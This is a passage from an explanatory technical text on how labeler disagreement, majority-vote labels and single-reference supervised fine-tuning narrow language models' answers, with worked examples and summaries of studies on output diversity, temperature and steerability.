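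The most recent of these experiments is less encouraging about what training can recover. Muhumuza, Ezra and Amiyo (2026), in *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values*, returned to *HateXplain*, where labelers had disagreed on 48.7% of the training posts. In the test set, 43% of the disputes were about whether a post was hate speech or merely offensive. They trained BERT, another small language model, in three ways:

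| Training method | Accuracy on undisputed posts | Accuracy on disputed posts | Average confidence when wrong about hate versus offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority labels | 80.1% | 57.9% | 71.0% |
| Soft labels | 80.2% | 57.7% | 64.8% |
| Separate labelers, then averaged | 82.6% | 54.5% | 49.5% |

Muhumuza and colleagues conclude that developers must change how they collect labels, because none of the training methods closed the gap in accuracy. But they measure accuracy as agreement with the majority label. When three labelers split two to one, a labeler picked at random from the three would match that label only 67% of the time. Any model that learned the whole range of opinion would also lose accuracy on this measure. The confidence figures are more informative, because the model trained on majority labels had the highest confidence when it was wrong about a contested post.

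### The case for one label

Some questions need one answer. A social media company that removes a post should also remove an identical post by someone else. If 70% of labelers favored removal and the company's model sampled "remove" 70% of the time, chance would decide which users lost their posts. People who disagree with a rule can at least learn what it is and challenge it, which they can't do with a random decision.

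A factual question has one right answer, even if most labelers get it wrong. If 70% of a panel believes a false medical claim, the minority's label is correct. This supports using a single label, but the developer should choose it by consulting an expert or a reliable source rather than by vote.

Many minority labels are also mistakes. Pandya and colleagues had an expert review 100 disputed posts from each of their two datasets. The expert found a reasonable basis for 69% of the disagreements in one and 76% in the other, and judged the rest to be noise. Voting is good at removing such noise. If each labeler independently mislabels 10% of clear examples, a majority vote of three will be wrong on only 2.8% of them. By the same calculation, the united group that forms 10% of the pool will win only 2.8% of such votes. Because a vote only counts labels, it suppresses sincere minority views as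 effectively as careless errors.

Voting can also be the safer choice when a developer doesn't understand how labelers make decisions. Cheng and colleagues found that training on all the labels works best if the model's assumptions about labelers are correct. If they are wrong, adding more labels per example may stop helping this method, while a classifier trained on majority labels keeps improving. Their theory assumes that labelers share one underlying rule and apply it imperfectly, which describes mistakes better than differences in values.

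A vote is also easy to carry out and explain. *Wisdom of the AI Crowd (AI-CROWD) for Ground Truth Approximation* (2026) combines labels from eleven language models by vote, partly because voting requires no training data. It also cites earlier work in which simple voting beat more complex methods with 10 to 20 fairly accurate labelers. But a vote cancels mistakes only when labelers make different ones, and models with similar training may make the same ones.

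#### Can demographics identify the missing view?

The average view of a demographic group is a poor guide to what any one member thinks, so giving each group its own label may not protect minority views. In *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation*, Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues (2023) gave a model information about labelers' gender, age, education and sexual orientation. They also tested versions with labelers assigned to groups at random. For women's judgements of toxic comments, the F1 score was 62.3 with real gender groups and 62.4 with random ones.

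That model had already learned from each person's own labels, so adding their demographic group might have made little difference. In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) therefore tested predictions for labelers who were not in the training data, using 147,297 labels from 2,614 labelers on five subjective tasks. Adding age, gender, race and education to the text barely improved these predictions. For labelers in the training data, these details helped mainly when someone had an unusual combination of them, which let the model identify the individual.

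Fleisig and colleagues did find that demographic details improved predictions, on a dataset that the 2023 study also used. Some of that improvement may have come from the details identifying individual labelers, since fewer than 9% of the distinct sets of demographic and survey answers belonged to more than one labeler. But giving the model explicit labeler numbers made its predictions worse, so this explanation is uncertain. Developers who want a group's views should still ask several of its members rather than assume that any one of them speaks for the group.

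### Enforcing a rule or recording opinions

Much of this dispute comes from using one kind of dataset for two purposes. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish prescriptive labeling, in which everyone applies a rule from the guidelines, from descriptive labeling, in which people give their own views. Enforcing a content policy requires prescriptive data, while learning what different people find hateful requires descriptive data.

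To demonstrate the difference, they randomly split 60 labelers into three groups of 20 and had each group judge the same 200 tweets.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two labelers. People who had only a short definition agreed with each other no more than people who gave their personal opinions. A developer who gives labelers a paragraph of instructions and then takes a vote may believe the result enforces a standard, when it reflects the opinions of whoever was on each panel.

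Disagreement in prescriptive data means that someone misapplied the rule or that the rule is unclear, so correcting it makes sense. Merging the labels in descriptive data removes the disagreement that the developer wanted to collect.

*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labeling, argues that high agreement scores require developers to eliminate dissenting labelers or labels. In the experiment, however, detailed guidelines increased agreement even though no one was removed. A kappa of 0.78 shows that the 20 labelers could apply the rule consistently, but they may still have thought it was wrong, and the people it affects may not accept it.

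Prescriptive labeling still requires someone to choose the rule, and minority views can be lost in that choice as easily as in a vote. But the rule is written down, so outsiders can criticise it if the developer publishes the guidelines. Even very detailed rules, such as the 300 pages of guidelines for Facebook's moderators that a whistleblower shared in 2021, leave gaps that labelers fill with their own judgement.

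### A ruling with a recorded dissent

Developers can act on one answer and still keep a record of the others. Xu and colleagues compare this to a court whose judges disagree. The majority issues one binding ruling, and the minority's opinions are recorded so later courts can use them. Similarly, a moderation system could apply one rule to every post while the dataset keeps each labeler's judgement. The preference dataset *HelpSteer2* originally included only the average of its labelers' scores, but an updated version includes each labeler's scores.

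The final label can sometimes record the dispute. Wan and colleagues describe a dataset in which five labelers judged how many people would agree that "It's okay to have abortion." Three chose "controversial", one chose "common belief" and one thought that people occasionally believe it. The vote made "controversial" the final label. If the only options had been "agree" and "disagree", the label could not have recorded the dispute.

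Unlike judges, who explain their dissents, most labelers only click a button, so a lone vote could be a principled objection or a slip. *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (2026) tries to infer the missing reasons by deriving rules from each demographic group's labels and comparing them with rules derived from the majority's. It recovers a sizable proportion of the judgements of harm that a majority vote would erase. But its rules can only make a text count as more unsafe, so they could not record the dissent of someone who recognises a tweet in African American English as harmless.

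A group's view can also be missing from the record because none of its members labeled the example. If three labelers were chosen at random, a group that forms 10% of the pool would have no member on 73% of panels. Developers could recruit members of targeted groups to judge hate speech, but Muhumuza and colleagues point out that this exposes those labelers to repeated abuse of people like themselves, and recommend fair pay, clear warnings, voluntary participation and mental health support.

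The comparison also doesn't explain when a dissent should change the ruling. Fleisig and colleagues would give special attention to the group that a comment targets, but some comments set two groups against each other, and both may have good reason to feel targeted. Courts can reconsider a ruling on appeal or in later cases, but a dataset's labels stay fixed unless its developer sets up a way to revise them. If a model is trained only on the final labels, its training data leaves out the dissents.

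## Why can training on one answer narrow what a model says?

Most chat prompts in an SFT dataset have one reference response, so the model is trained on only one answer even when qualified people would give several. Suppose a user asks which programming language a beginner should learn first, and 60% of qualified people would recommend Python, 30% JavaScript and 10% Java, all for good reasons.

The effect depends on how the developer chooses the reference answer. If the developer asks one qualified person at random for each such prompt, training moves the model towards recommending the three languages in roughly those proportions. If the developer always uses the majority's answer, training moves the model towards recommending only Python.

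### The loss is lowest when the model matches its data

Let p(y) be the share of reference responses that give answer y, and let q(y) be the probability the model gives that answer. (For simplicity, this treats a whole recommendation as one answer, although a model generates it token by token.) The average cross-entropy loss is

L(q) = −Σ p(y) log q(y),

where Σ means adding up over the three answers. Four possible models would have these losses:

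| Model's probabilities for Python, JavaScript and Java | Loss if references come from random people | Loss if every reference is Python |
|---|---|---|
| 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 60%, 30%, 10% | 0.90 | 0.51 |
| 90%, 8%, 2% | 1.21 | 0.11 |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | Infinite | 0 |

With randomly chosen people, the model that matches their proportions has the lowest loss, as in the earlier example of film reviews with conflicting labels. To see that no other model could do better, whatever the proportions, split the loss into two parts:

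L(q) = −Σ p(y) log p(y) + Σ p(y) log(p(y)/q(y)).

The first part is the entropy of the data, which the model can't change. The second part is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the data to the model, written KL(p‖q). Since log z is never greater than z − 1,

−KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log(q(y)/p(y)) ≤ Σ q(y) − Σ p(y) = 0.

The KL divergence is therefore never negative, and it is zero only when q equals p. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property strictly proper. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) explain in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that a forecaster can get the best expected score under such a rule only by reporting the true probabilities.

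With unlimited data, then, cross-entropy is lowest when a model matches its data, so training on canonical data produces a narrow model because the data are narrow. The lowest possible loss is zero on the canonical dataset and 0.90 on the varied one. A developer comparing these figures might think the model trained on canonical data had learned better, when its data were only easier to predict.

### A random answer and a canonical answer

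Both datasets contain one response per prompt, but they differ greatly in output diversity. For the random references, the chance that two independently drawn answers match, called the collision probability, is 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46. Its inverse is the effective number of answers, which is the number of equally likely answers that would give the same collision probability.

| | One random person per prompt | Majority answer every time |
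|---|---|---|
| Python, JavaScript and Java among the references | 60%, 30%, 10% | 100%, 0%, 0% |
| Collision probability | 0.46 | 1 |
| Effective number of answers | 2.17 | 1 |

A randomly drawn response is a noisy but unbiased sample of what qualified people would say. With 100 similar prompts, Python's share of the references would typically be within about 5 percentage points of 60%, and with 10,000 it would be within about half a point. The canonical dataset overstates Python's share by 40 points no matter how many prompts the developer adds.

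The individual training steps show how this affects the model. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, work out what one step does to the scores from which a model computes its probabilities. The step raises the score of the reference answer in proportion to 1 − q and lowers the score of every other answer in proportion to its own q. For a model that already gives the answers 60%, 30% and 10%, the changes are:

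| Reference response | Change for Python | Change for JavaScript | Change for Java |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python | +0.4 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| JavaScript | −0.6 | +0.7 | −0.1 |
| Java | −0.6 | −0.3 | +0.9 |

If six of ten prompts have the first of these references, three have the second and one has the third, the changes add up to zero for every language, and the model's probabilities stay the same. With canonical references, every step makes the changes in the first row, and nothing cancels them. The steps get smaller as Python approaches 100%, but they never reverse. Li and colleagues object that nothing naturally stops this process before the alternatives' probabilities approach zero. They also point out that it lowers the probabilities of good alternatives along with bad ones. For example, training on "I like coffee" also makes "tea" less likely.

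### When each prompt appears only once

The changes cancel only if the model treats similar prompts alike. For a prompt that appears once, the training loss is −log q(y), where q(y) is the probability the model gives to the single reference answer y. This loss is lowest when q(y) is 1. If the person who answered recommended Java, the model fits that prompt perfectly only by recommending Java every time. A model that memorised every pair would therefore have a collision probability of 1 on each training prompt, even though the developer had chosen the answers at random.

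Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, give a formula for the simplest possible learner, which just records how often each answer appeared for a prompt. If C is the collision probability among people and the learner has seen n answers to the prompt, its expected collision probability is

C + (1 − C)/n.

In the programming example, the average chance that two of the learner's answers name the same language is 1 after training on one answer, 0.73 after two, 0.51 after ten and 0.47 after a hundred. The recorded share of each language is correct on average even after one answer. But a single small sample is usually more lopsided than the population, so a learner that copies it will repeat itself too much.

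A language model can do better than this learner because it uses what it learned from one prompt to answer others. When a prompt has only one reference answer, the model has to estimate how common the other answers are from what it learned on other prompts.

In *Distributional Generalization*, Nakkiran and Bansal (2020) showed that neural networks can reproduce such frequencies even when they fit every training label exactly. They relabeled 30% of the cats in a set of images as objects, then trained a classifier to tell animals from objects, without telling it which animals were cats. On new images, it called roughly 30% of cats objects and classified other animals almost normally.

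However, the classifier always gave the same image the same label, so its labels varied only from one cat image to another. A language model that behaved similarly would recommend Python for some wordings of the question and Java for others, and a user who repeated the same wording would always get the same language. How far this applies to SFT is uncertain, since developers usually stop after a few passes over the data, before the model has memorised all of it.

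Baldelli, Kuriakose and colleagues (2026) provide more direct evidence in *Probabilistic Calibration Is a Trainable Capability in Language Models*. They asked 12 models for a random number from a stated mathematical distribution, then fine-tuned them in two ways. One method used ordinary cross-entropy on single numbers drawn at random. The other used soft labels that gave the correct probability for every possible next token. Both methods typically cut the error to between a quarter and a half of its original level on kinds of distribution left out of training. They performed about equally well with the same number of training steps.

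Random single answers can therefore teach a model a whole distribution. But Baldelli and colleagues drew 32 numbers for each prompt during training, whereas an ordinary SFT prompt has one response. The training also made many of the models worse at arithmetic problems.

A rare answer may not appear at all in a dataset with few similar prompts. With only ten prompts like the one about programming languages, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that none of the ten people recommends Java. *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Klypa and Cherednichenko, 2026) attributes the narrowing to the model neglecting rare patterns in the fine-tuning data and forgetting alternatives it learned in pretraining. A base model might have learned many arguments for Java from web pages, but each training step towards Python or JavaScript makes it less likely to use them.

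In *SED-SFT*, Chen, Liu and Meng (2026) blame the loss function. They write that cross-entropy drives a model to converge quickly on the single reference path, and they propose a modified loss. Their description is fair for one prompt with one reference, but it doesn't hold when many similar prompts have different references, because the changes from those references cancel.

### The mode lottery

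In *Escaping the Mode Lottery*, Amin, Yin and colleagues (2026) call the usual practice of training on one response per prompt a "mode lottery". A mode is a distinct kind of valid answer, such as one of the many correct ways to write a sorting function. One response shows the model one mode, and others may hardly appear in the data.

The word "lottery" fits when a response is chosen at random, because chance decides which mode the model is trained on. Over enough similar prompts, these chance differences average out. But Amin and colleagues also use the word for datasets that repeatedly show the most common, most highly rated or easiest answer. Adding more prompts does not help in those cases, because the same mode keeps being selected.

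The effect of training on one answer depends on how developers choose it. They often have a model generate several candidates for each prompt and keep one. If they keep one at random, the expected training step is the same as if they had trained on the candidates' whole distribution. If they keep the one that a reward model scores highest, they can favour a kind of answer that few people would choose.

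Suppose the candidates recommend the three languages in the proportions 60/30/10, and that the reward model always scores recommendations of Java slightly higher. The developer keeps a recommendation of Java whenever there is at least one among the candidates:

| Candidates per prompt | Java's share with random selection | Java's share with selection by reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 4 | 10% | 34% |
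| 16 | 10% | 81% |
| 64 | 10% | 99.9% |

Generating more candidates makes the bias worse. A slightly higher score from the reward model is enough to make a view with a 10% share the canonical answer. Amin and colleagues found the same tendency when they fine-tuned a Llama model on a dataset with 64 candidates per prompt. Choosing answers by reward produced the highest reward scores, but the least varied answers and the worst fit to unseen reference responses.

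Random selection preserves only the distribution of the candidates. If the teacher model that generated them recommends Python 95% of the time, more often than people do, about 95% of the references will recommend it too.

Amin and colleagues also tested whether similar prompts can make up for having one response each. They built a dataset with four paraphrases of every prompt and four valid responses, and measured the loss on responses the model had not seen:

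| Training data for each original prompt | Loss on unseen responses |
|---|---|
| One prompt, one response | 1.691 |
| One prompt, four responses | 1.622 |
| Four paraphrases, each with a different response | 1.616 |
| Four paraphrases, with nearly identical responses | 1.630 |

Four paraphrases of a prompt, each with a different response, worked about as well as four responses to one prompt, which supports the idea that models pool answers across similar prompts. Most of the improvement over a single pair also appeared when the responses were nearly identical, and different responses lowered the loss by only a further 0.014. Much of the benefit therefore probably came from having four times as many training pairs, although Amin and colleagues stress that the responses must differ for paraphrasing to work.

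### Can SFT also make a model too varied?

Skobelev and colleagues argue that SFT has no built-in tendency to narrow a model's answers. To measure this, they divide the model's collision probability by that of the target, meaning the distribution of answers the model should imitate:

R = C(q)/C(p).

A collision ratio R of 1 means the model repeats itself as often as the target does. A higher ratio means it repeats itself too often, which researchers call mode collapse, and a lower one means its answers are too varied. If people's answers are the target, the model that always recommends Python has a ratio of 1/0.46, or 2.17.

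They then separate the expected difference in collision probability into three terms. Imagine training the model many times, each time on a fresh sample of data. Let b(y) be the model's average probability for answer y across these runs, minus the true probability p(y). Then

expected C(q) − C(p) = Σ Var[q(y)] + Σ b(y)² + 2 Σ p(y)b(y).

The first term is the variance between runs and the second is the squared bias. Neither can be negative, so both make the model more repetitive. The third, which Skobelev and colleagues call alignment, can have either sign. It is positive when the bias favours answers that are already common and negative when it favours rare ones. Three versions of the programming example show how the terms combine:

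| What the model does | Variance | Squared bias | Alignment | Total difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorises one randomly drawn answer | 0.54 | 0 | 0 | +0.54 |
| Always gives the majority answer | 0 | 0.26 | 0.28 | +0.54 |
| Always uses probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30% | 0 | 0.08 | −0.20 | −0.12 |

The first two models both have a collision probability of 1, but for different reasons. Adding more answers drawn at random would reduce the variance in the first row, but adding more canonical answers would not change the second row. The third model gives the minority views too much weight, and its answers vary more than people's do.

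Skobelev and colleagues trained thousands of small models on two artificial languages whose true probabilities they knew, so that they could observe these terms directly. Models that started from random parameters and had the least data produced output that was too varied. At most dataset sizes, though, models repeated themselves too often, mainly because of variance and squared bias. In theory, a shortage of data can make a model's output more or less varied, but in these experiments it usually made it less varied.

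Their main theorem limits how large the difference can be:

|C(q) − C(p)| ≤ √KL(p‖q).

The KL divergence is the part of the cross-entropy loss that training can remove. If a model gives the three languages 58%, 31% and 11%, its KL divergence from the 60/30/10 target is about 0.001, so its collision probability must be within about 0.03 of the target's 0.46. The actual difference is about 0.015. As SFT brings a model closer to its target, it must also bring the model's diversity closer to the target's.

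The guarantee is weak for long answers because KL divergence adds up over tokens. Two probabilities cannot differ by more than 1, so the theorem is informative only if the total divergence is below 1. For a 300-token answer, the average divergence per token would have to be below about 0.003. Skobelev and colleagues acknowledge this problem and did not estimate the total divergence for their own experiments on long outputs.

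### Experiments with surveys and computer programs

Skobelev and colleagues tested the prediction on four instruction-tuned models with about 2 to 4 billion parameters. The data came from two US surveys, the General Social Survey and the American National Election Studies, and from the international World Values Survey. Each prompt described a demographic group, for example by age, sex, region and education, then asked a survey question with lettered options. The reference response was the letter one real respondent from that group had chosen.

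They compared each model's probabilities with the answers of groups that had at least 60 respondents. The table gives the median collision ratio before and after fine-tuning on the full training set, which had 1.5 to 4.7 million answers.

| Model | General Social Survey | World Values Survey | American National Election Studies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 2.11 → 1.00 | 2.42 → 1.00 | 2.05 → 0.99 |
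| Gemma 3 4B | 2.28 → 1.01 | 2.92 → 1.01 | 2.53 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 2B | 0.99 → 0.99 | 1.04 → 1.02 | 1.10 → 1.01 |
| Qwen3.5 4B | 1.61 → 1.00 | 2.02 → 1.01 | 1.77 → 1.01 |

Three of the models were far too repetitive at first, and SFT corrected them. The smaller Qwen model was about right before fine-tuning, but a small amount of training made it worse. Its ratio on the General Social Survey rose to 2.22, then fell to 0.99 with more data. After roughly 3,000 examples, the median ratio for every model on every survey was between 0.9 and 1.1.

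A model can have a ratio of 1 and still favor the wrong answers. One that recommended Java 60% of the time, Python 30% and JavaScript 10% would also have a collision probability of 0.46. So Skobelev and colleagues also measured how much probability would have to move between options to match the human answers. The median fell from 32–76% before training to 6–11% afterwards. The collision ratios also stayed close to 1 when the researchers compared the models only with respondents whose answers weren't used in training.

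The survey data suit SFT unusually well because they contain many independent answers to nearly the same prompt, which ordinary SFT data rarely do. The General Social Survey set has about 12,500 training answers per question, all from real respondents. The results show that cross-entropy can teach a model the spread of opinion when the data contain it. This is compatible with evidence that SFT on general instructions narrows survey answers. In *The Limits of Simulated Societies*, Ziaei (2026) found that the first fine-tuning stage of one model, Tulu 3, halved the spread of its survey answers.

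The second test used programming problems from CodeNet, a collection of solutions submitted to contests. Two long programs are almost never identical, so Skobelev and colleagues replaced exact matches with a similarity score from 0 to 1. The score depends on how many changes it would take to turn one program's structure into the other's, ignoring comments and variable names. Each model wrote 32 programs per problem.

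On the same problems, the two Gemma models' ratios fell from 1.04 and 1.64 before training to 0.97 each afterwards. The two Qwen models started more varied than the human programmers, with ratios of 0.74 and 0.84, and ended at 0.92 and 1.00. SFT therefore moved all four models closer to the human level of variety, whether they started above or below it.

The evidence for the Qwen models is weaker. The comparison excludes any output that isn't valid Python, and before training only 43% of one Qwen model's programs and 14% of the other's were valid. The model with 14% generated its reasoning first, with a limit of 1,024 tokens, so its starting ratio of 0.84 may be a poor guide to the programs it would have written with a higher limit.

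### When the target is itself a canonical answer

The theorem compares a model with the distribution that generated its training data. If every reference answer recommends Python, that distribution has a collision probability of 1, and so does a model that learns it perfectly. The ratio between them is 1, so the model's diversity matches the data exactly, but the ratio is 2.17 when the model is compared with qualified people. More data of the same kind would bring the model closer to the reference answers rather than to the range of answers qualified people give.

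The same limit applies to less extreme cases. If labelers follow a house style that prefers Python, or if the developer recruits them from companies that mostly use it, 85% of the references might recommend Python. SFT would then teach the model to recommend Python 85% of the time. The developer couldn't tell from the loss or the training data that only 60% of qualified people would recommend it, and would need a separate sample of those people to find out.

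Preference training after fine-tuning can again change the distribution of answers the model is trained toward. Skobelev and colleagues note that even the best possible model under such training may not match the distribution of people's answers, so a difference could remain even with unlimited data.

### Why a higher temperature does not bring lost answers back

A developer can make a trained model's answers more varied by raising the sampling temperature. Temperature T changes each probability to

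q_T(y) = q(y)^(1/T) / Σ q(z)^(1/T),

where the sum covers all possible answers z. At T = 1, the model samples from the probabilities it learned. Higher temperatures make the probabilities more equal, but they never change the order of the answers. They also apply the same formula to good and bad answers.

Suppose that, after training on canonical references, a model recommends Python with a probability of 97% and JavaScript, Java and HTML with 1% each. HTML is a wrong answer because it isn't a programming language. At a temperature of 3, Python falls to about 60%, the correct figure, but the other three each rise to about 13%, so about one user in eight is told to use HTML. JavaScript should be three times as likely as Java, but no temperature can separate them because the model gives them equal probabilities.

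The problem is worse in real text because systems usually apply the temperature at every token. If a higher temperature created a 1% chance of an unsuitable token at each step, about 87% of 200-token answers would contain at least one. *Sampling More, Getting Less* (2026) examines 14 models and finds that the models do not reliably rank valid next tokens above invalid ones, so settings that admit more valid tokens also admit more invalid ones.

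An answer that has become very unlikely may also be hard to get from the model in practice. If a model recommends Java with a probability of one in 100,000, a thousand samples have only about a 1% chance of including it. Raising the temperature enough to make Java common would first make many other unlikely answers common, most of them worse.

In experiments, raising the temperature can increase variety without restoring the right distribution. *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?* (2026) reports that an OLMo model needed a temperature of about 1.9 to match the entropy of its training text. At that setting, less of its output resembled the training text, and an independent language model scored the output as less plausible. Baldelli and colleagues likewise found no temperature at which models without the researchers' special training gave both valid numbers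 and the right distribution.

Ziaei tested two models fine-tuned on survey data with preference training. At temperature 0, where a model always gives its most likely answer, the spread of answers was 50% of the human level in one model and 62% in the other. Raising the temperature to 1 increased these figures only to 51% and 65%. The narrowness therefore came from the models' probabilities, not from always choosing the top answer. Ziaei did not test temperatures above 1.

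Higher temperatures can still be useful when someone can check the results. In *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026), a model given 100 attempts at each programming problem solved the most problems, about 91%, at a temperature of 2.6. But its correct solutions were similar in structure. They differed by 0.175 on a scale of structural distance, compared with 0.264 for a version of the model trained to write more varied programs, and the original model did not match that version at any temperature up to 3.0.

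## How much variation is lost in fine-tuning, and how much later?

Most developers publish only a finished model, so outsiders can't tell which stage of training made its answers alike. But the Allen Institute for AI publishes a copy of Olmo 3 after every stage. In *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026) measured how varied the answers were from 13 of these copies, each with about 7 billion parameters.

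They took prompts from 15 tests, which included summarising news, solving mathematics problems, writing stories and discussing contested topics. Each model wrote 16 answers to every prompt, and the researchers compared the answers in four ways:

- Meaning. A separate model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The score is the average distance between the 16 answers, and zero means they are all equivalent.
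- Effective number of answers. This estimates how many distinct answers the 16 amount to. It uses the same distances as the meaning score, so it is not an independent check.
- Wording. This counts the different words and phrases, adjusted for length.
- Logic. Another model judges whether pairs of answers contradict each other.

### Losses at each stage

Olmo 3 has two main lines of models. The Think models write out their reasoning before they answer, and most of their SFT data came from two teacher models. The Instruct models answer directly, and their SFT data came from more sources, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4.1. The table shows what share of the base model's diversity of meaning remained after each stage, averaged over the 15 tests.

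| | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| After SFT | 38% | 62% |
| After preference training | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

In the Think line, SFT removed 62% of the base model's diversity, and preference training removed a further 4%. In the Instruct line, SFT removed 38% and preference training a further 23%. Both lines ended with a little over a third of the original diversity.

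The Instruct figure for SFT is misleading on its own because that line started from the Think model after SFT, not from the base model. Diversity had already fallen to 38% of the base level, and the second round of SFT raised it to 62%. Karouzos and colleagues think the broader data probably caused the increase, but they acknowledge that retraining any low-diversity model might have a similar effect. A fair comparison would require fine-tuning the same base model on each dataset separately.

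The order of the stages also affects the later figures. The Think model had little diversity left by the time it reached preference training, so a loss of 4% at that stage doesn't show that preference training is harmless.

The results also varied considerably between tests. On TruthfulQA, which asks about common misconceptions, the Think model lost 66% of its diversity at SFT, while the Instruct model was 8% below the base level. On WildBench, a set of requests from real users, the Think model lost 52% and the Instruct model was 61% below the base level. Karouzos and colleagues' figures for individual tests contradict their statement that the Think model lost more on all 15. Reinforcement learning changed the averages little, but on GSM8K, a set of mathematics word problems, it reduced the Instruct model's diversity by 37% of the base level.

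Six other models were trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without SFT or preference training. They kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, but solved only 50% to 61% of the GSM8K problems on the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model and 93% for the finished Think model. Their outputs may have stayed varied partly because training had changed the models so little.

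Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the Think models' answers were alike because the models reasoned first. When the models skipped the reasoning, diversity did not recover on most of the tests, so the researchers concluded that the narrowing lies in the model's parameters. But when the finished Think model summarised Reddit posts without reasoning, its diversity score doubled from 0.16 to 0.32, close to the base model's 0.35. The summaries also got worse, so some of the added variety was probably of little use.

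### Contested topics

Diversity fell especially far on PRISM, a collection of prompts that includes many contested topics. SFT removed 75% of the Think model's diversity, and the Instruct model was 65% below the base level after its SFT. Both finished models kept 22% of the base model's diversity. Sixteen answers from the base model amounted to 4.6 distinct ones, compared with 1.6 for either finished model.

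The wording became more varied at the same time. On PRISM, the wording score rose from 0.24 in the base model to 0.74 in the finished Think model and 0.70 in the finished Instruct model. A user who asks the same question twice may therefore get two answers that are worded differently but make much the same points.

These figures do not measure how many viewpoints disappeared. A base model is bad at answering questions, and its 16 answers may differ because some ramble or miss the point. When GPT-4.1 mini compared answers to the PRISM prompts, it preferred the finished models to the base model more than 90% of the time. The logic score is also hard to interpret. The Think model's answers still contradicted each other slightly more often than they agreed, but Karouzos and colleagues could not tell whether the model was expressing different positions or was merely inconsistent.

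### Wrong answers and lost alternatives

Researchers can separate useful narrowing from harmful narrowing on tests with checkable answers. A model's answers become less varied when it stops making mistakes, and this narrowing is useful. Karouzos and colleagues therefore measured diversity among all 16 answers and again among only the correct ones. If diversity also falls among the correct answers, the model has lost legitimate alternatives.

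The table compares the base model with the finished Instruct model. The last column divides the drop in variation among correct answers by the drop among all answers.

| Test | All answers | Correct answers only | Share of the loss that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | 0.349 → 0.154 | 0.333 → 0.155 | 91% |
| GSM8K (mathematics) | 0.172 → 0.078 | 0.135 → 0.074 | 65% |
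| MBPP (short programs) | 0.291 → 0.069 | 0.196 → 0.058 | 62% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 → 0.093 | 0.123 → 0.091 | 10% |

The variety lost on HumanEval was nearly all wrong answers, while on IFEval it was nearly all among answers that followed the instructions. Karouzos and colleagues' own estimates rank the tests in the same order, but some are lower, such as 38% for MBPP. The HumanEval result is the least certain because the base model rarely solved those problems, and the comparison needs at least two correct answers to the same problem.

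Losing correct alternatives makes repeated attempts less useful, even in mathematics. One way to improve a model's accuracy is to ask it the same question many times and take the most common answer. With 16 attempts, this raised the base model's score on GSM8K from 56% to 80%. It raised the finished Think model's score only from 93.0% to 93.4%, because its answers were nearly all the same. On HumanEval, the Think model did better than the Instruct model with one attempt (87.7% against 81.2%), but worse when one correct program out of 16 was enough (95.7% against 98.2%).

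### Training a model towards one side

A model that always gives the same answer to a neutral question might still give a different one on request. For example, an assistant might suggest a recipe with meat by default but switch once the user mentions being vegan. Counting the different answers to a neutral prompt can't show whether the model has kept this steerability.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) deliberately trained models towards one side of a disagreement. They used 2,953 questions about everyday decisions, each with two reasonable answers, such as whether to plan a trip in detail or leave the itinerary open. The questions cover six cultural dimensions, including individualism versus collectivism and comfort with uncertainty versus a preference for structure.

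For each dimension, they fine-tuned one copy of a model on answers from one side and another copy on answers from the other side. They did this with GPT-4.1 mini, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 4, and held back all questions about work and family for testing. They then gave each copy three tests on new questions:

- Default. The model chooses an answer with no hint about which side to take.
- Steerability. The prompt describes one side as a principle and tells the model to follow it. The model passes a question only if it follows both sides when asked.
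- Recognition. The prompt describes one side and asks which of the two answers expresses it. Again, the model must be right for both sides.

The table gives the averages for Llama 3.1. The last column shows the effect of an attempted repair.

| | Before training | After one-sided SFT | After repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chooses the trained side by default | 50% | 100% | 90% |
| Follows either side when asked | 88% | 0.9% | 95% |
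| Recognises both sides | 76% | 11% | 94% |

Steerability had fallen to 27% after only 48 training steps of one question each. The effects were almost as strong on questions about work and family, so the models had learned a general preference for one side rather than particular answers.

The recognition test separates two explanations for the loss of steerability. A model might identify the answer the user wants but not give it, or it might fail to identify that answer. Dierking and colleagues found that recognition also failed on most of the questions where steering failed. They then fine-tuned the Llama models on recognition questions alone. This restored steerability, although the training never required the model to follow a side, and in most cases the default preference remained.

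The repair does not prove that lost recognition caused the lost steerability. The two kinds of prompt have similar wording, so practice on one may have helped with the other. The repair also had side effects. In one of the 12 repaired models, only 21% of free-text answers were still usable.

The fall from 88% to 0.9% also overstates the damage. A model that always picks the trained side fails every question on the steerability test, even though it obeys half of the instructions. When Llama could write freely instead of choosing from answer options, it could still argue for the other side on request. On a scale where 4 is neutral and 7 is full agreement with the requested side, its average for the untrained side fell from 6.28 to 5.12. Training on multiple-choice questions may have taught the models a habit of picking one kind of option, whatever the question was. That would explain why a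 small amount of further training undid it.

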